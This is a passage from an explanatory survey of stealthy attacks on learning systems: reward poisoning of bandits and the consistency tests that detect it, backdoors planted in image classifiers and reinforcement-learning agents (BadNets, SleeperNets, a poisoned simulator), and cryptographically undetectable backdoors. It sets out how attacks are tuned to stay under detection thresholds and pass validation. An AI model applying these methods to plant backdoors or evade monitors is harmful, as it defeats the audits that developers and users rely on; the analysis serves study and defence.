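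In another of their experiments, shortening the pendulum raised the total reward but lowered the rewards at some of the normally steady steps, and the tests detected the drop. An attack with the same effect would have perfect reward stealth by the definition of Liu and colleagues, but an observer who checked the rewards step by step could still discover it.

### What the attacker has to want

Most attacks on agents aim to lower the return. When an attack makes a game-playing agent lose points, the drop in score is both the damage and the evidence of the attack. No attack of this kind can have reward stealth with zero tolerance. With a tolerance of η, it can reduce the victim's return by at most η per episode, so it can only cause a small loss repeated over many episodes.

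An attack that lowers the return does not necessarily make the agent violate safety limits, since a slow robot earns little reward and rarely breaks the speed limit. When Liu and colleagues tested an attack that minimises the return, the return fell by about 65 points in Car-Run, 82 in Drone-Run and 180 in Ant-Run, while the average safety cost stayed at or near zero in all three.

Reward stealth is therefore useful only to an attacker whose goal lies outside the reward, such as a safety violation or, with a backdoor, behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Whether a goal lies outside the reward depends on how the developer designed the reward. Suppose a monitor for Car-Run subtracts one point from the return for every unit of safety cost. The normal score is then 560.7 and the attacked score 441.0, a fall of 21%. Any penalty above about 0.35 per unit would put the attacked score below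 the normal one. A penalty of one point would have this effect in all four tasks where the attack raised the return.

Liu and colleagues prefer to keep the reward and the safety cost separate, arguing that a combined score is hard to interpret and that choosing the right penalty takes expert knowledge of the task. This is a good reason to train agents on separate signals, but a monitor can still use both. As a defence, Zhu and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when the reward looks normal while the safety cost rises, or when the observed cost differs from the cost the agent's own networks predict. Such a monitor works only if it can measure the safety cost in time.

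### Who sees the true reward

Comparing returns requires someone who knows what rewards the agent actually received. This is easy in a simulation, because the program that runs the environment computes every reward from the true state. But the policies that Liu and colleagues attacked only turn observations into actions and cannot track their returns, and nobody in the experiments monitored the returns either.

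An agent needs rewards to learn but can act without them once training is over, so a deployed agent may receive none. Rewards may also be missing during learning. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the standard theory assumes an agent always observes its rewards, and studies agents that see some of them only occasionally or never. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) gives this assumption as a reason the standard model does not fit many real applications.

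Both papers use a model in which a separate process, the monitor, determines what the agent learns about its reward. In the version described in *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent receives a substitute for the true reward at some steps and nothing at others. In one example, the agent can push a button to switch the monitoring on, but it is then penalized for as long as it can see its rewards. An agent that leaves the monitoring off to avoid the penalty could lose most of its true return without seeing any sign of it, so every attack would be stealthy to that agent.

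An attacker can also hide a fall in reward when the victim calculates the reward from its own sensors. Suppose a delivery robot earns one point per metre, measured by a wheel sensor, and normally covers 100 metres. If an attacker makes it cover only 90 and falsifies the sensor so that it still reports 100, the true return falls by 10% but the return that the robot calculates doesn't change.

This attack is not stealthy under Liu and colleagues' definition, which uses the true return, but it is completely stealthy to the robot, even though it was designed to reduce the return. The claim that such attacks cannot have reward stealth therefore holds only for an observer whose measurements the attacker has not altered, such as a warehouse manager who follows the robot with a separate tracking system. An attacker may also falsify the reward signal directly while the agent is still learning. A paper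 that reports reward stealth should specify whose calculation of the return it used and which of its inputs the attacker could change.

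## Rewards that stay consistent while the agent learns

An agent that is still learning has no record of normal returns, so it cannot tell whether its own return is abnormally low. It can still check whether the rewards it has received so far are consistent with one another. Researchers have worked out this kind of stealth most precisely for the multi-armed bandit, the simplest problem of learning from reward.

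### Bandits and reward poisoning

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of *N* options, called arms after the lever of a slot machine, and receives a random reward. A news site that learns which headline attracts the most clicks faces this problem. There are no states. Each arm's rewards vary around a fixed mean that the learner does not know, so it must try every arm but also make use of the best one it has found. Two standard algorithms do this:

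- Epsilon-greedy usually pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far, but with a small, shrinking probability it picks an arm at random. (The "epsilon" is this probability, not a perturbation budget.)
- UCB1, short for "upper confidence bound", gives each arm a score and pulls the arm with the highest one. The score is the arm's average plus 3σ√(log *t*/*n*), where σ is the noise level, *t* the round and *n* the number of times the learner has pulled the arm. Arms it has rarely tried get a larger bonus.

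In reward poisoning, an attacker changes the rewards before the learner sees them, usually to make the learner prefer a target arm that is not the best. The attack succeeds if both the share of rounds spent on other arms and the average change to the reward per round approach zero as the number of rounds grows. Suppose arm A gives an average reward of 0.9 and arm B gives 0.2, with a noise level of 0.1, and the attacker wants the learner to pull B.

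Early papers treated an attack as stealthy if its total change to the rewards was small. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, write that the attacker keeps this total small to avoid detection. When they altered records of 1,000 rounds with five arms, the 2-norm of the changes was less than 2% of the 2-norm of the original rewards when the target was UCB, and less than 10% when it was epsilon-greedy.

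Such attacks need to falsify few rewards because a learner that has come to estimate an arm's reward as low seldom pulls that arm again. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) simulates an attack on a UCB learner with two arms. Under attack, the learner pulled the worse arm in all but two of ten million rounds, compared with 156 rounds without the attack. The attack never alters an arm's first reward, so it altered only one reward in the whole game, which is about as stealthy as an attack can be when stealth is measured by a budget.

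### The homogeneity test

Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, showed that a simple test can catch attacks like this one. It is a test of homogeneity, which checks whether a series of measurements could all come from the same distribution:

1. After each pull, compute the average of all the rewards the arm has paid so far.
2. Draw an interval around that average, extending a distance β(*n*) on each side.
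3. Report an attack if the intervals of any arm have no point in common.

The half-width of the interval after *n* pulls is

β(*n*) = √[(2σ²/*n*) × log(π²*Nn*²/(3δ))]

where log is the natural logarithm and δ is the error level that the learner chooses. Without an attack, all of an arm's averages estimate the same true mean. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval in the game contains the true mean of its arm, so the intervals have that point in common. The chance of a false alarm during the whole game is therefore at most δ. The *n*² in the formula makes the intervals a little wider to allow for checking after every pull.

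With two arms, a noise level of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the half-width is about 0.31 after one pull. If A's first reward is 0.9, its first interval runs from 0.588 to 1.212, and the upper end of every later interval must be above 0.588.

| Pulls of A | Half-width | Lowest average that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.138 | 0.450 |
| 100 | 0.053 | 0.535 |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | 0.568 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.581 |

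An attacker therefore cannot push A's average below about 0.535 after 100 pulls without setting off the alarm.

Wang and colleagues call an attack stealthy if, in any environment, the test reports it with probability at most δ. Because δ is only an upper limit on the false alarm rate, a stealthy attack can set off the alarm more often than normal rewards do. If the noise in the two-arm example follows a bell curve, normal rewards set off the alarm in less than 0.6% of games. An attack that set it off in 5% of games, more than eight times as often, would still count as stealthy.

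### Why earlier attacks fail the test

When the learner pulls A for the second time, the attack by Jun and colleagues lowers the reward until A's average is below B's by a safety margin. With settings like those in their simulations and first rewards of 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B, A's average has to fall to −0.52, so the attacker must replace a reward of about 0.9 with one of −1.95. A's second interval then runs from −0.78 to −0.27, far from its first, and the test detects the attack immediately.

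The attack by Liu and Shroff subtracts less as the attacker's estimates of the means improve. Suppose the learner pulls B first, and pulls it in almost every round once the attack has begun. If the estimates are accurate, the attacker subtracts about 1.32 from A's first reward but only 0.75 from its hundredth. A therefore seems to improve from −0.42 to 0.15, which is also too large a change for the intervals to still share a common point.

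Subtracting the same amount from every reward an arm gives would pass a consistency test, because it shifts all of that arm's averages equally. Jun and colleagues describe such an attack but consider it impractical, since the attacker has to know how much better the other arms are than the target. If the attacker subtracts too little, the learner still prefers an arm that is better than the target.

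### The first reward

The attacker can use earlier rewards to judge how far to lower an arm's rewards, but it has none when the learner pulls its first arm. Suppose that arm is A and the learner sees a reward of 0.9. To pass the test, the attacker must then keep A's long-run average above 0.588, and a learner that compares averages will go on preferring A to B.

Wang and colleagues prove that an undetected attack on UCB1 almost certainly fails if the first reward exceeds the target's true mean by more than β(1). In the example, the excess is 0.7 and β(1) is 0.31. By their formula, the learner almost certainly pulls B in 10,000 rounds at most 50 times or 7.7 times the total change to the rewards, whichever is larger. To get 9,000 pulls of B, the attacker would have to change the rewards by at least 1,160 in total, or about 0.13 for each pull of B. An attack does not count as successful if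 the total change it needs grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

If the excess is below β(1), they construct an attack that is stealthy and usually succeeds. It keeps the first arm's average as low as the test allows. It lowers each of the other arms by a constant amount, using the first arm's reward as a guide. Whether the attacker can succeed therefore depends on a single random draw. With B as the target, the first reward must be below 0.512:

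| True mean of the first arm | Chance of a first reward below 0.512 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.6 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.4 | 87% |

This limit applies only to the first arm the learner pulls. If a third arm has an average reward of 5 and the learner pulls it after A, the attacker can subtract 6 from every reward from that arm, and the arm's intervals will still overlap. The limit also depends on the first reward that the learner *sees*, and an attacker who knows the means in advance can lower that reward by the same amount as all the later ones.

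Wang and colleagues prove a similar limit for epsilon-greedy with the same threshold, but its constants are very large. In the two-arm example, even with the least exploration the theorem covers, the upper bound on pulls of B exceeds the total number of rounds in games shorter than about 100,000 rounds, so the bound excludes no possible outcome in those games.

### Learners that make random choices

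UCB1 is deterministic, so the same rewards always lead to the same choices. Wang and colleagues prove a more general limit, with a threshold of 2β(1), for algorithms that do well whenever every arm's average rewards stay close to its true mean. If an arm's intervals share a point, its rewards are consistent with that point being its true mean. An algorithm that always does well on such rewards must settle on the arm that looks best. If the first reward is above the threshold, the attacker cannot make the target look best without setting off the alarm or changing the rewards too much.

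A randomized algorithm only has to do well for most outcomes of its coin tosses, which an attacker can exploit. Wang and colleagues construct an algorithm that behaves like UCB1 unless the rewards match a secret code. The code depends on earlier coin tosses, so ordinary rewards practically never match it for long. An attacker who sees which arm the learner has pulled can supply the matching reward. The attacker alters rewards only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, at most 14 times in 10,000 rounds, and the learner pulls the target arm in nearly all the other rounds. The false rewards for each arm are close enough together to pass the test.

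This algorithm is effectively UCB1 with a backdoor, and nobody would deploy it. Its existence shows that no limit of this kind covers every randomised learner, but not that the common ones are open to attack. Epsilon-greedy, for example, is randomised and still has a limit. For Thompson sampling, a popular method that pulls each arm with probability equal to its chance of being the best, Wang and colleagues prove neither that a limit exists nor that an attack succeeds.

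### Simulations

Wang and colleagues simulated games with 10 arms for 10,000 rounds and with 30 arms for 20,000 rounds. They ran each experiment 20 times, with a noise level of 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Against UCB1, the test caught Jun and colleagues' attack with high probability, usually as soon as the learner had tried every arm once. This held even when the first arm was only slightly better than the target, probably because some of the other arms were much better and the attacker had to lower their rewards a lot.

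To test how much the first reward matters, they set it above the target's mean by either 0.29 or 0.43, which are 20% below and 20% above β(1), or 0.36 with ten arms. Their stealthy attack made the learner pull the target more and more often throughout the game when the excess was 0.29, but failed when it was 0.43. The same happened with epsilon-greedy, which is useful evidence because the theorem for that algorithm does not cover games this short.

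The simulations stopped counting pulls of the target once the test had reported an attack. They show how quickly the test detects an attack, but not how much reward it would save, which depends on what the learner does after the alarm. The rewards were also independent, and the learner knew their noise level exactly. If the learner assumes twice the true noise, every interval doubles in width and the attacker can alter rewards more without being detected. If it assumes too little noise, even unaltered rewards can set off the alarm.

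### Low rewards and inconsistent rewards

Checking for consistency can give a different answer from checking whether rewards are low. The table applies both checks to arm A, with an observer who knows that A normally pays 0.9:

| What happens to arm A | Are the rewards low? | Are they inconsistent? |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker subtracts 0.8 from every reward | Yes | No |
| An attacker spares the first reward, then subtracts 0.8 from the rest | Yes | Yes |
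| An attacker spares 100 rewards, then adds 0.5 to the rest | No | Yes |
| After 100 pulls, A's true mean falls to 0.4 | Yes | Yes |

The consistency check needs no outside record of what reward A should give, so it suits a learner that starts with no data. Its weakness is that it can mistake an ordinary change in rewards for an attack. In the last row there is no attacker, but if every reward equals the current mean, the test still reports an attack 26 pulls after the mean falls. Rewards often change this way in news and shopping, as headlines go stale and tastes shift, so a learner there would get many false alarms.

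A developer who expects drift can widen the intervals. If an arm's true mean may vary within a band of width *v*, adding *v*/2 to every half-width keeps the false alarm rate at or below δ, but it also lets the attacker push the average lower by *v*. With *v* = 0.2, the lowest average that passes after 100 pulls falls from 0.535 to 0.335. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) describes 2024 work by Yang and colleagues on attacks against bandits of this kind, where rewards may change over time within a limit on the total change.

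Sometimes an adversary changes the real rewards instead of falsifying them. In *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026), another player lures a UCB learner with an option that gives high rewards at first and lower ones later. According to the paper, a test for sudden changes could expose this trap if the drop is large enough for the test to detect. Because such changes can be real, an inconsistency shows that the rewards changed but not whether anyone tampered with the data.

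### Fake records

An attacker who cannot alter real rewards may be able to add false ones. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker cannot rewrite the ratings of thousands of restaurant customers but can register fake accounts. Zeng, He and colleagues also criticize earlier attacks for using unlimited changes, which a system could filter out or flag. They keep their fake rewards within the valid range, such as one to five stars, and write that this makes the fake data indistinguishable from real interactions.

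Rewards can each be valid but still form an implausible series. One simple attack adds a batch of fake records that all have the lowest valid reward. If 90% of readers click on a headline, 100 non-clicks in a row are all valid values, but real readers would practically never produce them.

The homogeneity test could miss even this, because it is weak when rewards are only 0 or 1. The usual noise level for such rewards is 0.5, which makes β(1) about 1.56 with two arms. That is wider than the range of possible rewards, so the first reward places no limit on the attacker. After 100 real views with a 90% click rate, an attacker could add 100 non-clicks and halve the average to 45% without triggering an alarm. A test that used only the latest 20 rewards would detect the change immediately.

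In *Beyond Reward Suppression* (October 2026), the attacker adds fake records to a log before the learner starts and cannot interfere afterwards. The paper measures the attacker's effort by the number of records added. Later rewards are genuine, so in principle the learner could compare them with the log. But if the fake records make a good arm look bad, the learner rarely pulls it and collects few of the rewards that would expose the attack.

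### Agents that move between states

In full reinforcement learning, a direct consistency check would have to compare rewards for the same action in the same state, but a robot with continuous sensor readings may never return to exactly the same state.

*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the Bellman equation, which connects different states by setting the value of an action equal to the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The detector looks for deviations from this equation. If the agent has an "information advantage" over the attacker, the probability of detecting the attack approaches 1 over time, with few false alarms. This holds even if the attack starts after the monitoring does.

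Other recent work on poisoning still equates stealth with small changes. *When Critics Disagree* (2026) attacks an agent that controls a wireless network by occasionally subtracting a limited amount from its reward. The paper calls the attack stealthy because the changes are minor, sparse and irregularly timed. Irregular timing helps against an observer looking for a fixed pattern, but a test that averages rewards over many steps could still detect the shift.

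Some learning problems resist attacks that make only small total changes to the rewards, even without a detector. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies problems in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. Suppose a learner knows that a drug's benefit is proportional to the dose, and doses of 1, 2 and 3 units give rewards of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. An attacker who wants the learner to choose 2 units must leave the reward for that dose unchanged or alter it in almost every round. But from a reward of 0.6 for 2 units, the learner can infer a reward of 0.9 for 3 units, so it still prefers the larger dose. The paper gives an exact condition for when an attack can succeed with a total change to the rewards that becomes negligible relative to the number of episodes. This condition concerns the attacker's budget, whereas Wang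 and colleagues' limit comes from the risk of detection.

A learner may also recover from poisoning without detecting it. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) trains a model against an attacker so that the model learns to make good choices even when some of the rewards in its history are false. In tests with five-armed bandits, the model lost a lot of reward in the first rounds of an attack and then improved.

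## Normal performance until a trigger appears

A test for consistent rewards runs during training, but many developers test only the finished model. A backdoored model can pass their tests because the test data do not contain the trigger that sets off the planted behaviour.

Two numbers describe a backdoor in a classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of normal test inputs that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the label the attacker wants. The attack is stealthy to someone testing the model's performance if clean accuracy is as high as they expect. Neither number alone shows that a model has a stealthy backdoor, because a model with no backdoor also has normal clean accuracy, and a model that gives the attacker's label to every input has a success rate of 100%.

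*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) adds a third number, the false triggering rate, which is how often the attacker's behaviour appears without the trigger. For example, a backdoored programming agent might delete a file when it reads a certain phrase, but also in one of every 500 ordinary tasks. Those extra deletions would lower its success rate on ordinary tasks by at most 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to detect on most benchmarks, but a user would notice the missing file.

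### Stickers on stop signs

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) consider a developer who pays an outside company to train a neural network. The developer tests the network on data the company has never seen and accepts it if its accuracy reaches a target *a*\*. The target might come from a contract or from the accuracy of a simpler model the developer trained in-house.

In the first experiment, the network classified handwritten digits, and the trigger was one bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the corner of the image. The attacker added images with the trigger and false labels to the training set. In one version, each digit with the trigger was labeled as the next digit. A developer testing this backdoored network on clean digits would have seen an error rate of 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% of a normally trained network. When the trigger was present, the backdoored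 network gave the attacker's label more than 99% of the time.

The second experiment used American traffic signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and the attacker wanted the network to classify a stop sign that had the sticker on it as a speed-limit sign.

| | Normal network | Yellow square | Bomb picture | Flower picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, all signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
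| Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | – | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that all three networks would pass a validation test because their average accuracy is close to normal. But accuracy on speed-limit signs, the label the attacker had given the false examples, fell in all three, by 12 percentage points in the network whose trigger was a bomb sticker. A developer who checked each type of sign separately would have been much more likely to notice a problem.

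The accuracy target also limits how much damage the attacker can do. In a third experiment, a developer retrained a backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs. The attacker had first strengthened the backdoor by multiplying the signals into the neurons that respond to the trigger by a factor *k*:

| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Normal network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
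| *k* = 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| *k* = 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| *k* = 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| *k* = 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

With a target of 70%, the developer would accept the networks with *k* = 1 and *k* = 10 and reject the other two.

An accuracy test also doesn't measure activity inside the network. In a backdoored network that classified American traffic signs, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. Someone who already had a picture containing the trigger could find these neurons by comparing the network's activity with and without it.

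### What an auditor of the training data sees

An auditor who reads the training set could discover these attacks without testing the network. A stop sign labeled "speed limit" is an obvious mistake. To avoid detection, an attacker can use fewer poisoned examples or give them labels that look correct.

The digit attack worked when poisoned pictures made up 10% of the training set. Suppose an auditor checks 50 pictures at random and recognises any poisoned ones among them. The chance of missing the attack is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. *Narcissus* (2022) describes a backdoor that needs to poison only 0.05% of the training set, which the same auditor would miss about 97.5% of the time.

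Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed that an attacker can poison a training set without any control over its labels. Suppose the attacker wants the finished network to call one particular fish a dog. The attacker takes a picture of a dog, *b*, and the picture of the fish, *t*, and searches for a picture *x* that minimises

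‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖²

Here *f*(*x*) is the output of the network's second-to-last layer for input *x*, and both norms are 2-norms. The first term makes this output similar for *x* and the fish. The second keeps *x* looking like the dog, so an honest person labels it "dog". When the developer trains the network on *x* with that label, the boundary between the two classes shifts, and the network can then classify the fish as a dog.

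A single poisoned picture made the network misclassify the target picture in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. Accuracy on other pictures started at 99.5% and fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. This was an easy case for the attacker because only the last layer was retrained, and it had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training pictures (1,801). The network could therefore fit every training picture, including the poisoned one.

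When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers of a different network, one poisoned picture no longer worked. With 50, each overlaid with the target at 30% opacity, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the false label was "dog". They found the overlay noticeable at 50% opacity and often hard to recognise at 30%. These are their own impressions of small pictures, which are weaker evidence than an experiment in which people look for the overlay.

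This attack has no trigger. The network mislabels an unaltered target picture, so there is nothing to notice at test time, but the attack controls the label of only that one picture. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) combine correct labels with a trigger in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. They alter the training pictures so that their ordinary content is hard to classify, which makes the network rely on the trigger instead.

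*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) notes that backdoors with correct labels generally need more poisoned examples and succeed less often. If a picture of a dog is labeled "dog", the network can learn the label from the dog and ignore the trigger. *Narcissus* is an exception that keeps the correct labels and poisons only a tiny share of the data. *Checkerboard* (2026) also aims for both, with a trigger that the attacker can calculate from a fixed formula without first training a network.

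In what the literature calls "clean-label" attacks, the labels are correct, but the images still contain alterations that someone could find. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) contrasts these with "dirty-label" attacks such as BadNets.

A person may also see the trigger when the attacker uses it. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) treats avoiding this as a separate requirement and describes one trigger that changes a single colour value in one pixel. Gu and colleagues' yellow square is easy to see, but a Post-it note on a stop sign might not make anyone suspect an attack. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, such a trigger is non-suspicious but not indistinguishable.

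### The same idea for agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent's normal performance is measured by return instead of accuracy. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) defines two objectives for the attacker. Let π be a normally trained policy and π⁺ a policy trained under attack. Let *s*⁺ be the state *s* with the trigger added, and *a*⁺ the action that the attacker wants. *V*(*s*) is the expected return from state *s* onward in the original task.

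- Attack success is the average of π⁺(*a*⁺|*s*⁺) over all states. The attacker wants it as close to 1 as possible.
- Attack stealth is the average of |*V*_π⁺(*s*) − *V*_π(*s*)| over all states. The attacker wants it as close to 0 as possible.

Reward stealth at test time compares one policy with and without a perturbation. Attack stealth compares a poisoned policy with a separately trained normal one, both without the trigger, and counts differences in either direction. The definition does not specify how much difference is allowed. Allowing none would be too strict, because even normal policies differ when trained with different random seeds. A fair test would check whether the poisoned policy differs from a normal one more than normal policies differ from each other.

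### SleeperNets and its guarantee

Earlier backdoor attacks on agents rewarded the target action with a fixed bonus whenever the trigger appeared during training. This can ruin stealth, because the agent may learn to take a slower route to collect more bonuses. SleeperNets instead calculates each false reward from what the agent would earn later.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the next state is worth 10, so its discounted value is 9. In a triggered state, the attacker replaces the true reward with 1 for the target action or 0 for any other, minus 9, so the agent receives −8 or −9. Adding back the discounted value gives 1 or 0, so the agent's best choice no longer depends on what happens afterwards. The attacker also corrects the reward just before the trigger so that the agent neither gains nor loses by reaching a triggered state.

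Rathbun, Amato and Oprea prove that a policy for this altered task is optimal in triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there, and optimal in normal states if and only if it is optimal in the original task. A training algorithm that finds an optimal policy for the altered task therefore gives the attacker complete success and perfect stealth.

The theorems do not guarantee that training will find an optimal policy. They assume that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows the exact value of every state, which the real attack has to estimate from the rest of the episode. They also do not limit how unusual the false rewards look. If the next state were worth 1,000, the agent would receive −899 or −900. The paper names this as the attack's main limitation, since a developer who scans the rewards for outliers might detect the attack.

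SleeperNets had a 100% success rate on all six tasks tested, including driving, Bitcoin trading and Atari games. The table compares it with two earlier attacks on three of the tasks. The first percentage in each cell is the success rate, and the second is the return without the trigger, as a share of a normal agent's return.

| Task | SleeperNets | TrojDRL-W | BadRL-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | 100%, 99.0% | 57.2%, 91.4% | 0.2%, 100% |
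| Safety Car | 100%, 96.5% | 86.7%, 81.3% | 70.6%, 83.6% |
| Car Racing | 100%, 97.0% | 73.0%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 98.1% |

BadRL-M has the best stealth score on Highway Merge because it barely planted a backdoor. Under the paper's definition of stealth, a rise in return is also a deviation, but the paper caps the ratio at 100%, so the table doesn't show unusually high returns. Each figure is an average over only three training runs. On Safety Car, the standard deviation for SleeperNets was 25.4 percentage points, so the true effect on return could be zero or much larger than the 3.5% loss in the table.

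### A simulator that stops obeying

An attacker does not need access to the rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker supplies the simulator where the victim trains an agent. The victim calculates the rewards separately, so the attacker can neither see nor change them.

In the Daze attack, the simulator occasionally shows the agent the trigger. If the agent responds with the target action, training continues as if the trigger had never appeared. If it does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for several steps. Random actions yield little reward in most tasks, so the agent learns to take the target action when it sees the trigger.

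Its two theorems resemble those for SleeperNets and likewise cover only optimal policies. They state that any optimal policy in the altered simulator always takes the target action when it sees the trigger, and is also optimal in the original task. The proof assumes that acting at random is never optimal. The second property, stealth, holds because an agent that always takes the target action when it sees the trigger is never made to act at random, and the simulator is otherwise accurate.

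The table gives results for nine tasks, averaged over five training runs. Both return columns show returns without the trigger, and the figures after ± are standard deviations. In the first five tasks, where actions are continuous, an action counts as the target if every component is within 0.2 of the target's corresponding component.

| Task | Target action with the trigger | Return, Daze | Return, normal training |
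|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 1,628 ± 100 | 1,736 ± 95 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 2,322 ± 345 | 2,085 ± 287 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | −5.1 ± 0.7 | −5.4 ± 1.5 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 227 ± 14 | 238 ± 2 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 393 ± 89 | 441 ± 19 |
| Q\*bert | 99.3% | 18,052 ± 883 | 17,322 ± 1,773 |
| Frogger | 99.9% | 480 ± 88 | 380 ± 89 |
| Pacman | 99.4% | 592 ± 169 | 629 ± 237 |
| Breakout | 97.6% | 466 ± 31 | 477 ± 9 |

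The return fell in five tasks and rose in four. Most of the changes are small compared with the spread of the results. The clearest exception is Intersection, where normal agents performed so consistently that a 5% fall is more than five of their standard deviations. A developer with several normally trained agents might notice the fall, but someone whose only simulator is the attacker's has no normal agents for comparison. In Frogger the return rose by 26%. The paper presents this as an advantage of Daze, although its definition of stealth would count the rise as a deviation.

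The paper's two main measures, the rate of target actions and the return without the trigger, don't show how much return the agent loses when the trigger appears. That loss can be estimated from the rewards for Intersection, where a robot earns 200 points for crossing safely and loses 100 if it hits another robot. A crash scores at least 300 points less than a faultless crossing, so a return of 227 would become −73 or lower. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues also tested the attack on real hardware. The poisoned robot normally waited for the other one to pass, but it accelerated and crashed when a cross-shaped piece of foam was in view.

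The attack leaves evidence in the training record that a test of the finished agent would miss. The trigger appeared in 0.3% or 1% of training steps, and the simulator substituted random actions in up to another 2.3%. A developer who compared each command with what the robot did could find steps where the two didn't match. However, developers often deliberately randomize a simulator to make a policy more robust, and the paper warns that an attacker could hide the altered steps among these variations. It recommends using simulators whose code the developer can inspect.

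### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, ask whether a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone who examines the whole model. Their definition compares a normal training algorithm with an attacker's version, which also produces a secret key for altering inputs. Let *D* be a test that examines a classifier and answers 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

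|Pr[*D*(backdoored) = 1] − Pr[*D*(normal) = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount

The first probability is the test's detection rate and the second is its false alarm rate. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a size parameter *n*. "Negligible" means that, for every power *c*, the difference is smaller than 1/*n*ᶜ once *n* is large enough.

The definition has three versions, which differ in what the test may use:

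| Version | What the test may use |
|---|---|
| Statistic-access | Averages over the data, such as accuracy |
| Black-box | The classifier's answers to any inputs the tester chooses |
| White-box | The complete classifier, including all its weights |

A developer who measures clean accuracy uses the first kind of access. For this version, the definition allows a fixed margin ε instead of a negligible one.

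Goldwasser and colleagues show how to plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier. The attacker adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If it is, the component overrides the classifier's answer. Without the key, no efficient program can find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who inspects the network may still find the component that checks signatures.

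Their white-box construction applies to a simpler kind of model, in which training never changes the random weights of the first layer. The attacker follows the normal training algorithm but replaces its random numbers with ones that look like draws from a bell curve, except that they cluster in evenly spaced bands along one secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input reverses the sign of every feature in the first layer, which reverses the classifier's answer. The guarantee assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. A second construction, for another type of network, assumes that it is hard to find a hidden sparse pattern in random data.

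Other people can use a backdoor even if it is white-box undetectable. Anyone who sees an input both before and after the attacker alters it can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add that in the lattice construction, an efficient attacker without the key can do even better than the person who planted the backdoor.

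Bogdanov and colleagues construct a different backdoor for deep networks with a random first layer that compresses the input. The backdoor lets the attacker find very different inputs that produce nearly the same output. Even for tests with unlimited computing power, the gap between the detection and false alarm rates is limited, though the limit is not negligible. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers to *m*, the limit is roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. Compressing 10,000 numbers to 100 would therefore limit the gap to about 10 percentage points.

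Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the lattice-based backdoor with ordinary scientific software. Their statistical tests found no difference between clean and backdoored models in weights or behaviour. This shows that the construction works in practice, but a few tests that find no difference are much weaker evidence than a proof covering all efficient tests. The proof concerns what happens as *n* grows and does not establish how large a particular model must be for its backdoor to escape detection.

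The white-box proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues also cover only networks with a single hidden layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extend the approach to modern, pre-trained image classifiers.

All these constructions require the attacker to control the model's weights or the random numbers used in training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot keep the trigger rule secret by cryptographic means. The model must learn the rule from those labels, so a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it by running the same training.

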